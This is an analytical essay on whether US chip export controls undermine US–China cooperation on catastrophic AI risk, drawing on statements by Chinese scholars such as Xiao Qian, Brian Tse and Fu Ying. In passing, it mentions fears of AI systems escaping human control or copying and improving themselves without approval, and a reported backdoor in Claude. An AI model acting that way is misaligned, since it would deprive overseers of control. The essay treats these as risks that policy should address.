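# Chinese AI safety scholars on chip export controls and US–China work against catastrophic AI risk

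## The people, the chip rules and the joint work at stake

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. These restrictions are export controls, government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. Supporters say the controls at least allow more time to make powerful AI safe. Some Chinese AI safety scholars say the controls deprive the two countries of the cooperation needed for safety.

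Both camps worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm from AI, such as an AI-aided biological attack, a major cyberattack or the loss of human control over AI systems. Both expect this risk to come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these models. The camps disagree about whether withholding chips from China reduces or increases the risk.

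### The scholars and their institutions

Academics in China are more involved in policy than a Western reader might expect. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe them as main channels for policy ideas who often advise senior leaders of the Communist Party. They add that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. A professor at a leading Beijing university therefore has some access to party leaders but limited room to contradict them.

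Most of the scholars in this dispute work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian is the centre's deputy director, and Sun Chenghao is a fellow there who studies US foreign policy. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, runs a separate Tsinghua institute on international AI governance. Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

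Andrew Yao, another Tsinghua professor, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is probably the bluntest of the group. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction from AI. Brian Tse is founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and a colleague, introduces Concordia as an independent organisation.

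These people do not all make the same complaint. In many of their texts, they blame geopolitics or "technology restrictions" in general and do not mention chips. A scholar can also fear catastrophic risk without having a public view on export controls.

Several of them meet foreign colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where leading Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Yao is one of the main conveners, and Xue signed two of the first three statements. In the first statement, from a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.

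The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is newer and closer to the state. Its founders launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. According to Singer and colleagues, its main function is to represent China in discussions abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members do. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government and its influence on Chinese policy are unclear.

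### The American chip rules, 2022–2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. Many of them use technical thresholds. If a chip's performance exceeds a set level, the seller needs a licence to ship it to any buyer in China. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence.

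BIS issued its first broad package of controls in October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools, including many made outside the United States. That drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which both have important toolmakers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review by a critic of the policy, describes the two countries as unwilling. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made slower versions for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds so that the controls covered those chips too. In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese companies in the chip supply chain, and brought more chipmaking tools under control.

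In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

After that, the argument in Washington turned to particular chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits, and the chip is used mainly for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, said in July that it would license them, and agreed in August to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging domestic companies from buying the chip.

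The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late 2025, Donald Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the administration began to consider licence applications case by case, according to Reuters's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper generation, to which the H200 belongs. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

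Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips. BIS restricted this with a rule released in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has just under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days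 to get a licence. BIS also extended licensing to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the measure was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage from the rule that is more direct about the aim, describing it as undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

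Diplomacy already affects the timing of such measures. Trump left for Asia the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026), Trump suggests that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

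Congress, meanwhile, wants to put more of the policy into law. In early December 2026 three bills were on their way into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their contents:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. BIS does not allow such sales now, but an administration can change its own rules and could not change a statute. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
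- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and would give those governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the three bills was law yet. Beijing had protested in July, when the plan to use the defence bill emerged, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

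Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts", while Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". Both descriptions fit, because Washington has granted and withdrawn permission to sell particular chips while mostly widening the range of goods, buyers and countries under control. These reversals also make the Chinese scholars' claim easier to check. If chip controls harm talks on AI risk, the talks should have gone better when Washington loosened the controls.

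### The safety case for the controls

Supporters of chip controls argue that they serve safety because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and which customs officers can stop far more easily than software or ideas. On this view, a government that controls the chips has some control over who builds the most dangerous systems and when. Specialists call this approach compute governance, and they call the policy of withholding computing power from a rival compute denial. Supporters expect a China with fewer chips to reach dangerous capabilities later. The delay would give the leading developers time to test and secure their models without a rival close behind, and it would keep strong tools for hacking or bioweapon design away from a rival state for longer. Some Chinese developers have also released models without the safeguards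 against misuse that American companies such as Anthropic prioritize. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic asked for strict chip controls on China and better testing of models for national security risks. Another argument is that China would have more reason to accept a bargain on the leading countries' terms if it were well behind in the race.

Much of this depends on whether the controls slow China down, and the evidence is mixed. Chatham House accepts that they limit the computing power of Chinese companies, but notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a different lesson from DeepSeek in May 2025, saying that with unlimited computing power it "might become a closer competitor". His remark is quoted in The Cairo Review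 essay, whose writer argues that the policy is a mistake and has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, because no such regime can work without China. The complaint about lost cooperation is therefore also made in the West.

### Talks, and what joint work would consist of

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between governments, such as the meeting of American and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 means talks among outside experts only, such as IDAIS and many exchanges between Chinese and American think tanks. In track 1.5, officials meet with outside experts. Experts can try out ideas that no government is ready to endorse, but they cannot commit a government to anything, so a good track 2 meeting may have no effect if officials on either side do not take up its ideas.

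People hope these talks will lead to four kinds of joint work: red lines, shared evaluation, incident notification and crisis contact. None of these requires the United States to sell chips to China. The scholars' case therefore has to depend on the controls' indirect effects, such as those on trust, on officials' willingness to keep meeting, or on whether Chinese and American organisations can work together at all.

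Red lines are things that both sides agree no AI system should do. Participants at an IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed several. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and another was that no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction.

Such a line is of little use unless someone can tell when a model is getting close to it. Shared evaluation, meant to make this possible, is joint or coordinated testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, including agreed methods and exchange of results. Testers may check whether a model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack, or whether it will advise a user on making a dangerous chemical. Some members of CnAISDA already test for dangerous chemical advice in ways similar to foreign evaluators, although Singer and colleagues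 caution that the quality and nature of the Chinese tests are sometimes unclear. Two institutes might only agree on methods. They might each run the same tests on their own country's models and compare the results, or they might open their models to each other's testers, which would require much more trust.

Incident notification is a promise to tell the other side quickly when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm that could cross a border. Governments made a similar promise about nuclear accidents in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. Crisis contact is a standing line between officials for use once something is going wrong, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. If an AI agent running in one country broke into the computers of the other's power grid, officials in the second country would have to decide within hours whether it was an attack or an accident,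 and they would need someone in the other government to call.

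## What the scholars argue, step by step

The safety case against the chip controls is scattered across op-eds, interviews and panel remarks, and often takes up only a sentence or two of a text about something else. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. The worst AI risks cross borders, and neither the United States nor China can deal with them alone.
2. Joint work on those risks needs some minimum of confidence between the two countries.
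3. People in China read the American controls as containment, an attempt to hold back the country's technological rise, and this lowers their confidence in the United States.
4. The safety lost in this way outweighs the time that the controls gain.

If all four premises are true, the controls make an AI catastrophe more likely, even though some supporters want them for safety reasons. The first three show only that the controls have a downside. Someone could accept that downside and still support the controls because they value a longer American lead more than better talks. The policy conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise.

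The third premise combines a claim about how people in China see the controls with a claim about what follows from that view. Chinese scholars are good sources on the view, but their word does not settle whether it leads officials to cancel meetings or laboratories to withhold test results. The premise can hold even if the Chinese view is mistaken, because American officials could care only about safety and still lose Beijing's confidence.

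Nearly everyone in the group asserts the first premise. Xiao Qian states the second premise more plainly than the others do. She and Brian Tse assert the third, and Fu Ying asserts a broader version that does not mention export controls. The fourth is mostly implied.

### Risks that no country can manage alone

The call for global action at the first IDAIS meeting rests on the first premise. Andrew Yao convened that meeting with Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and two Western scientists, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yao and Zhang were also among Xue Lan's co-authors on the *Science* article. Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a Chinese translation of the article on its website in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章*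 (2024).

Zeng Yi told a Beijing seminar in September 2024 that countries work on AI safety because each faces risks it cannot fully anticipate, not to compete for influence. China Daily published his remarks in *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024).

The Chinese government holds much the same position. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global governance framework based on consensus. MIRI, an American institute that warns about superhuman AI, collects this and other Chinese statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A scholar in Beijing therefore takes no political risk by asserting the first premise, and asserting it reveals little about the scholar's view of chip export controls.

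The premise is also open to question, because a risk can cross borders and still be one that a single government could reduce, if all the companies able to create it were in that government's territory. Some supporters of the controls hope for something like this. The scholars have to assume that China will be at or near the frontier whatever Washington does. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, makes this assumption. Its experts argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to bring the world to an effective framework, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

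### Fu Ying, February 2025

During the AI Action Summit in Paris, Fu was asked how China and the United States could cooperate on AI. She said that few people saw much promise in cooperation, and that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" (CISS, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). She used the same sentence in an op-ed later that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025).

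In both texts she describes two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, one about applications already in use and the other about future risks from the technology. She then adds a third level, geopolitical interference, which makes the rivalry itself one of the hazards. She had held a similar view for years. When Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked her in Beijing in 2019 how China saw the matter, she told him that if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

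Fu does not mention chips, export controls or any particular American rule. Her readers probably thought of chips first, since Washington had issued new chip rules in December and January. But "efforts to block" could equally cover limits on investment or the transfer of know-how. She also does not explain how a bad atmosphere prevents any specific work. In the same op-ed, Fu writes that leading Chinese scientists are in close touch with their foreign peers and broadly agree with them about safety. If so, the damage she has in mind is mainly to relations between governments.

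### Brian Tse, September 2025

Tse was more specific in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in late September 2025. The host asked whether people in China fear secret American AI projects in the way that many Americans fear Chinese ones. Tse said there was less fear on the Chinese side, then brought up export controls himself. He said the Chinese AI industry sees the controls as an attempt to stifle China's progress and keep the United States on top, and that this has caused resentment. The automatic transcript garbles some names, but the meaning of this passage is clear.

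He added that much of the computing power in question goes to civilian uses such as medical diagnosis, so the controls could deny ordinary Chinese people a better life. He thinks foreigners often miss this point. He called the result a "bottleneck" for addressing shared concerns such as the risks of advanced AI. He said export controls were perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to common ground with the United States, "at least from the Chinese perspective".

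This is the strongest claim any of the scholars makes about the controls, but Tse hedges it with "perhaps" and "one of", and he is reporting a perception. His evidence is what he hears in his work with national standards committees, Chinese AI companies and international safety forums. He does not cite a survey, an official or a cancelled meeting. He is well placed to report how the industry feels, but less so to judge what would make the Chinese government withdraw from talks.

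Later in the conversation, Tse described another way the controls could do harm. He was discussing a proposal by three Americans, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for great powers to deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Tse objected that nobody could agree on what should trigger the sabotage. He noted that some American AI leaders expected human-level AI by 2027 while Washington was restricting exports, and that someone in Beijing could already take this as a race for a monopoly on superintelligence. On this account, the controls cause resentment and also serve as evidence of what the United States intends to do with its lead.

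In the same interview, Tse counted it as progress that the two governments had met on AI risk and agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and he credited unofficial dialogues with building scientific consensus on frontier risks. All of that happened while the chip controls were in force. These examples are consistent with his remark about a bottleneck, which slows a flow without stopping it, but they count against reading the remark to mean that the controls make cooperation impossible.

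### Xiao Qian, November 2025

Xiao (2025) sets out the third premise more fully than anyone else, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao was responding to a proposal by the American researcher Melanie Sisson about which military AI risks the two countries should tackle first. Xiao thought the proposal would run into a more basic problem, the security dilemma. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950 for a situation in which states make others less secure by trying to protect themselves, and everyone ends up worse off.

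In her account, China first made Washington wary with its industrial plan "Made in China 2025", its Belt and Road programme of foreign investment and its heavy spending on high technology. The United States then tightened export controls on critical technologies, screened foreign investment more strictly, restricted technology transfers and put several Chinese firms on the Entity List. She writes that China sees these steps as meant to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. The mistrust has "severely narrowed the space for dialogue and cooperation" on AI governance.

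Fu blames one side, whereas Xiao describes a security dilemma, in which both sides can act in good faith and still do damage. Xiao's argument is therefore easier for an American official to accept. It is also harder to use against the chip controls in particular, because she lists them alongside other causes, including investment rules and American talk of "winning the AI race". She does not estimate how much each contributes to the narrowing.

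She wants both governments to define the sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate, stop expanding them, and work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles and best practices. She does not ask Washington to lift any controls, so her proposal would leave the existing chip rules in place, but it would be a reason not to extend them.

### Xiao Qian and Xue Lan, spring 2026

In April 2026, Xiao returned to the subject in the *South China Morning Post*, prompted by an American complaint that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In Xiao (2026), *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, she argues that treating so much technology as a security matter complicates international cooperation, "even as it makes dialogue in critical areas" more urgent.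 This added urgency complicates the third premise. If mistrust makes an accident more dangerous, it also gives governments a stronger reason to talk, so it could help or hinder talks overall.

A week later, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke online at a US Capitol event on the existential risks of AI, hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together to deal with the threat. Xue said that efforts so far were fragmented and not very effective because people are uncertain about the risks, the technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to agree on guardrails.

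Sanders later pressed Xue on the last of these, reminding him that he had once called geopolitical rivalry the "big elephant in the room" and asking what could be done about it. According to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by I-AIIG, the institute Xue runs, he first talked about the story people tell of an AI race between the two countries, which he considers inaccurate. He then proposed joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". That reason is the first premise, but he did not bring up export controls, so the third premise is missing, at least as a claim about them.

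Such proposals face opposition in Washington. A *Washington Post* editorial headline called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter on Chinese affairs, reports both reactions in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. On the panel, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejected the idea behind the second premise, saying that shared dangers can make countries collaborate "even if they don't trust each other at all".

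Trump visited Beijing two weeks later, and the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published as the visit began, mentions export controls once, listing them with investment restrictions and technology alliances as policies that Washington increasingly frames in terms of national security. Xiao mainly criticizes the zero-sum outlook behind these policies. She argues that if each side treats every AI advance by the other as a loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when it is most needed. She also reports that Chinese and American experts had quietly continued unofficial talks for years despite the tension, and had discussed loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks.

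Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao was even more positive. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) notes that the two countries had made some constructive progress on AI even as their technological competition intensified, citing the 2024 meeting in Geneva as an example.

### Xiao Qian, September 2026

By September the new dialogue was close, and Xiao (2026) wrote about how to keep it from failing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* gives the clearest statement of the second premise. She writes that experts already discuss many of the technical issues in IDAIS and other unofficial meetings, so the main obstacles are political. Progress in official talks is likely to depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence".

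She then says it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, were less inclined to describe every AI development as a move in a strategic rivalry, and left room for sustained technical contact. She does not ask them to remove existing controls. In principle, Washington could meet her first request by publishing a new rule a month after a meeting instead of a week before it.

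The article also faults both governments. Xiao writes that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. Beijing calls for substantive technical talks but has not published its own agenda, which leaves much of the agenda to the Americans. Her examples of mistrust include American limits on imports of Chinese humanoid robots, Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and a Chinese government database's report of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. She does not mention chips. She also describes shrinking contact between researchers and attributes some of their reluctance to the fear that taking part could make later travel or academic exchange harder, which easing the chip controls would not change.

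Xiao wrote the piece for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, according to an editor's note on the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Its tone may be mild because she was writing for Americans, and also because a dialogue was now in prospect and a small request about timing was more likely to succeed than a general complaint. The remote-access rule came out in November, just as Trump set off to meet Xi. This was the kind of timing she had warned against, although the meeting was a summit rather than an AI dialogue.

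### Who does not mention chips

The people most worried about losing control of AI often say nothing about export controls. Zeng is one example. He told students at Peking University in November 2025 that global AI governance was at risk of failure, and that every country needed the ability to build its own data centres. Data centres need chips, but the account of his talk in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025) does not mention chips. Neither do the remarks he and Xue made at the Capitol, which Pekingnology collected. In a February interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng discusses why safety should come first.

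In July 2025 Yao said that human-level AI was arriving faster than expected, and that safety mattered all the more because such systems lack the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He does not seem to have publicly connected these warnings with export controls. Zhang's part in IDAIS and in the *Science* article shows that he takes extreme risks seriously, but not what he thinks of the chip rules.

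Xue's silence on American chip controls is a little more telling, because he has at least mentioned chips. In a speech published in July 2026, mostly about how society adapts to AI, he briefly described them as the bottom layer of AI's technology stack and named Nvidia, Intel and AMD alongside the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The full text, in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), does not mention American controls. He has also been willing to criticise Washington. In an interview with *People's Daily* the same month, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on governance at present, and called loss of control the most concerning type of AI risk.

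Fear of the authorities is a weak explanation for this, because Beijing regularly denounces the chip controls and a Chinese professor could safely do the same. Some of these scholars may not want a warning about human survival to sound like a trade complaint, or they may consider other obstacles more important. Their texts do not show which explanation is right.

The official position also makes it harder to know what the scholars who do speak up think. When Fu condemns American efforts to block China, she agrees with her government, so an outsider cannot tell how far the remark reflects her own judgement. Xiao and Tse give better evidence of their own views when Xiao criticises Beijing for having no public agenda and Tse says that Chinese people in AI are less fearful of America than Americans are of China.

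Other Chinese specialists readily mention chips. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai gave an interview, published in August 2026 by the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in which she divides recent American policy into three stages of restriction and mentions semiconductor controls in describing the Biden years. In May the center had followed the MATCH Act and the American debate over chip sales in some detail. Xiao and Sun do discuss the subject in CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026), a podcast from the week of the Beijing summit, with Xiao as host and Sun as a guest. A segment of about two and a half minutes covers shared risks "under the shadow of chip export controls".

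Yet the digest of Chinese expert opinion that Concordia AI published after that summit does not mention chip controls. The digest covers Xiao, Sun, Cai and the think tank mentioned above, and it came from Tse's own organisation eight months after he called the controls perhaps one of the most significant issues. A summary of other people's views need not match his, but the omission suggests that the controls were not among these experts' main concerns when the talks resumed.

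### How strong the claims are

Only Tse treats the controls as a main obstacle. In her articles of November 2025 and May 2026, Xiao treats them as one irritant among several, along with investment limits and the language of racing. In her September 2026 article, she also describes a wider problem, but her requests concern only timing, rhetoric and room for technical contact. Fu's view of the controls is difficult to determine. Her word "poisoning" is as strong as any the scholars use, but she applies it to American policy in general, so it cannot be counted as a strong claim about chips. Xue makes no claim about the controls. He lists geopolitics third among three problems, and the first two would remain even if Washington dropped every restriction.

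These claims lead to different predictions. If the controls are a main obstacle, talks on AI risk should stall when Washington tightens them and recover when it loosens them. If they are one irritant among several, their effect may be real but too small to separate from the effects of the others. If timing matters most, a new rule issued just before a meeting should delay or spoil it, while the same rule at a quiet moment should do little harm. Quoting Fu, Tse and Xiao together as saying that "export controls block safety cooperation" merges these claims, even though the evidence could support one and not another.

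None of them makes repealing the controls a condition for working together, either. Tse's own plan for cooperation does not include export controls. Under it, the leading AI powers would agree on red lines, test models continuously for early warning signs and prepare joint emergency procedures.

### The cost they do not weigh

To defend the fourth premise, someone would have to estimate how much time the controls gain, what developers do with that time, how much risk joint work could remove, and how much of that work the controls prevent. The scholars offer no figures for any of these.

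The scholars' arguments suggest that the controls gain little time. Tse said in The Cognitive Revolution interview that the controls had spurred China's own chip industry. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, which takes more electricity, but China has plenty. The host replied that Western analysts expected Nvidia and its suppliers to make more than ten times as many chips as Chinese producers over the following five years. Tse did not dispute the estimate, but pointed again to China's energy supply and to the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He had also said that the controls could hold back medical and other everyday uses of AI, which they can do only if they actually limit computing power. Xiao accepts both effects, writing that outside controls are closing off China's usual ways of acquiring technology and speeding up innovation at home. The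 controls might therefore gain considerable time now but much less in ten years.

Even a small gain could be worth having if joint work would achieve little. Supporters of the controls also think the lead itself makes developers more careful. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that companies in both countries would rush their products out with less safety testing if Chinese models caught up, as Domino Theory reported. The scholars imply in response that a lead protects nobody from an accident in the other country, or from an accident that the other government mistakes for an attack. Xiao comes closest to saying this when she warns that, under distrust, officials may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a hostile act. But to address that danger she proposes emergency contact points between the two governments, which they could set up without lifting the chip controls.

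## Does cooperation need trust first?

Xiao Qian is the clearest source for the second premise, that joint work on AI risk needs a minimum of confidence between the two countries. But how much she asks for has changed. In November 2025 she called rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". By March 2026 she thought deep trust was out of reach and wanted the two countries to cooperate anyway.

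### A precondition or a product

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, attributes part of the difficulty of cooperating to a difference in diplomatic culture. She writes that Western governments tend to think rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomats more often think trust has to exist before cooperation starts. When relations are bad, an American official might therefore propose joint testing to repair them, but a Chinese official might see the proposal as a request to expose sensitive technology to a hostile power. According to Xiao, the Chinese side often judges that the risks of joint testing outweigh the benefits.

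If she is right, anything that lowers Chinese confidence also reduces cooperation, whatever Americans think about whether trust must come first. She does not mention chips in this article. She blames American-led alliances that exclude China and the American habit of treating AI as a national security issue.

Xiao gives no diplomatic example to support the contrast, and the history of scientific exchange only partly supports it. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the US National Academy of Sciences began trying to restore contact with Chinese scientists in 1963 but made little progress until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. The political opening came first, as Xiao's account would predict. But over the next five years, while the two governments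 still had no full diplomatic relations, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, then used the exchanges to help bring about formal relations in 1979. China seems to have needed a political signal before it would start, but some of the trust came from the exchanges themselves. The two countries also had a common adversary in the Soviet Union.

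Xiao does not hold the strict version herself. In the same article she says that AI is changing the Chinese way of thinking, because an out-of-control system can do harm across borders and alliances. She calls "strategic mutual trust" unrealistic under current conditions and instead wants limited technical cooperation on matters that are not very politically sensitive, such as exchanging information about accidents, agreeing on baseline safety principles and keeping a channel open for crises. The purpose would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

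Two months later Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, called for willingness to engage "even in the absence of trust". She expected small steps, such as parallel exercises on AI accidents and agreement on terminology, to rebuild a minimal level of trust over time. She had attributed this view to the West in March. That month she also hosted a CISS podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), whose title suggests that trust could result from dialogue.

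In her September article, Xiao seems to return to the earlier position, asking for a minimum of mutual confidence. Yet she also describes emergency contact points there as a first confidence-building measure. Her statements are consistent if she has two kinds of trust in mind. One is trust that the other country's long-term aims are harmless, which she has given up on for now. The other is trust that it will keep a particular promise, such as answering an emergency call or not using shared test results as grounds for sanctions. Chip controls plainly damage the first kind. Their effect on the second is less clear, because a government can restrict chip sales for years and still answer emergency calls.

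### Whether the chip controls fit a security dilemma

In the November 2025 article where she describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, Xiao breaks John Herz's idea into four elements and finds each in the competition over AI. No authority stands above states, and no binding treaty covers the technology. Each side is unsure what the other intends. Each takes measures to protect itself, such as the American export controls. Everyone ends up less secure. Her evidence for the last element is thin, because she cites an American defence survey and the Munich Security Report for a widespread sense of insecurity, which has many possible causes besides technology policy.

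A state can threaten others without meaning to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes. The same ships could raid any country's coast or cut off its trade, so other countries had reason to fear them whatever Britain wanted. American officials have a similar problem with chip export controls. They may want only to keep dangerous AI away from the Chinese military, but the same chips also serve hospitals and factories, so Chinese officials cannot tell from the controls alone whether Washington fears Chinese weapons or Chinese growth.

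However, the theory applies to states that have fundamentally compatible goals and seek only security, according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article in the journal *World Politics* on Jervis's work. If one state also wants to get ahead, another state that suspects this is not misreading it.

American leaders often say openly that they want to get ahead. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, recall Trump's statement in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. His decision to allow H200 sales is more ambiguous. The 25 per cent fee is hard to explain on purely defensive grounds, because it does not make a chip less dangerous in Chinese hands. The sales are also hard to explain as containment, since a government determined to hold China back would not have allowed them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant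 to undermine companies' ability to train advanced models, which could come from fear of what the models might do or from a wish to keep Chinese companies behind.

Talk of winning does not prove aggressive intent either. Some Americans believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that on this assumption even a state concerned only with its own survival would want to be first. They think racing would be a mistake but treat the motive as defensive.

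Not everyone in China accepts this frame either. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, writes that the military AI competition "is not simply" a security dilemma, because neither country merely wants to preserve the status quo. Both hope new technology will change things in their favour, which Qi considers more dangerous. Qi is writing about weapons and command systems, but the point also applies to chips.

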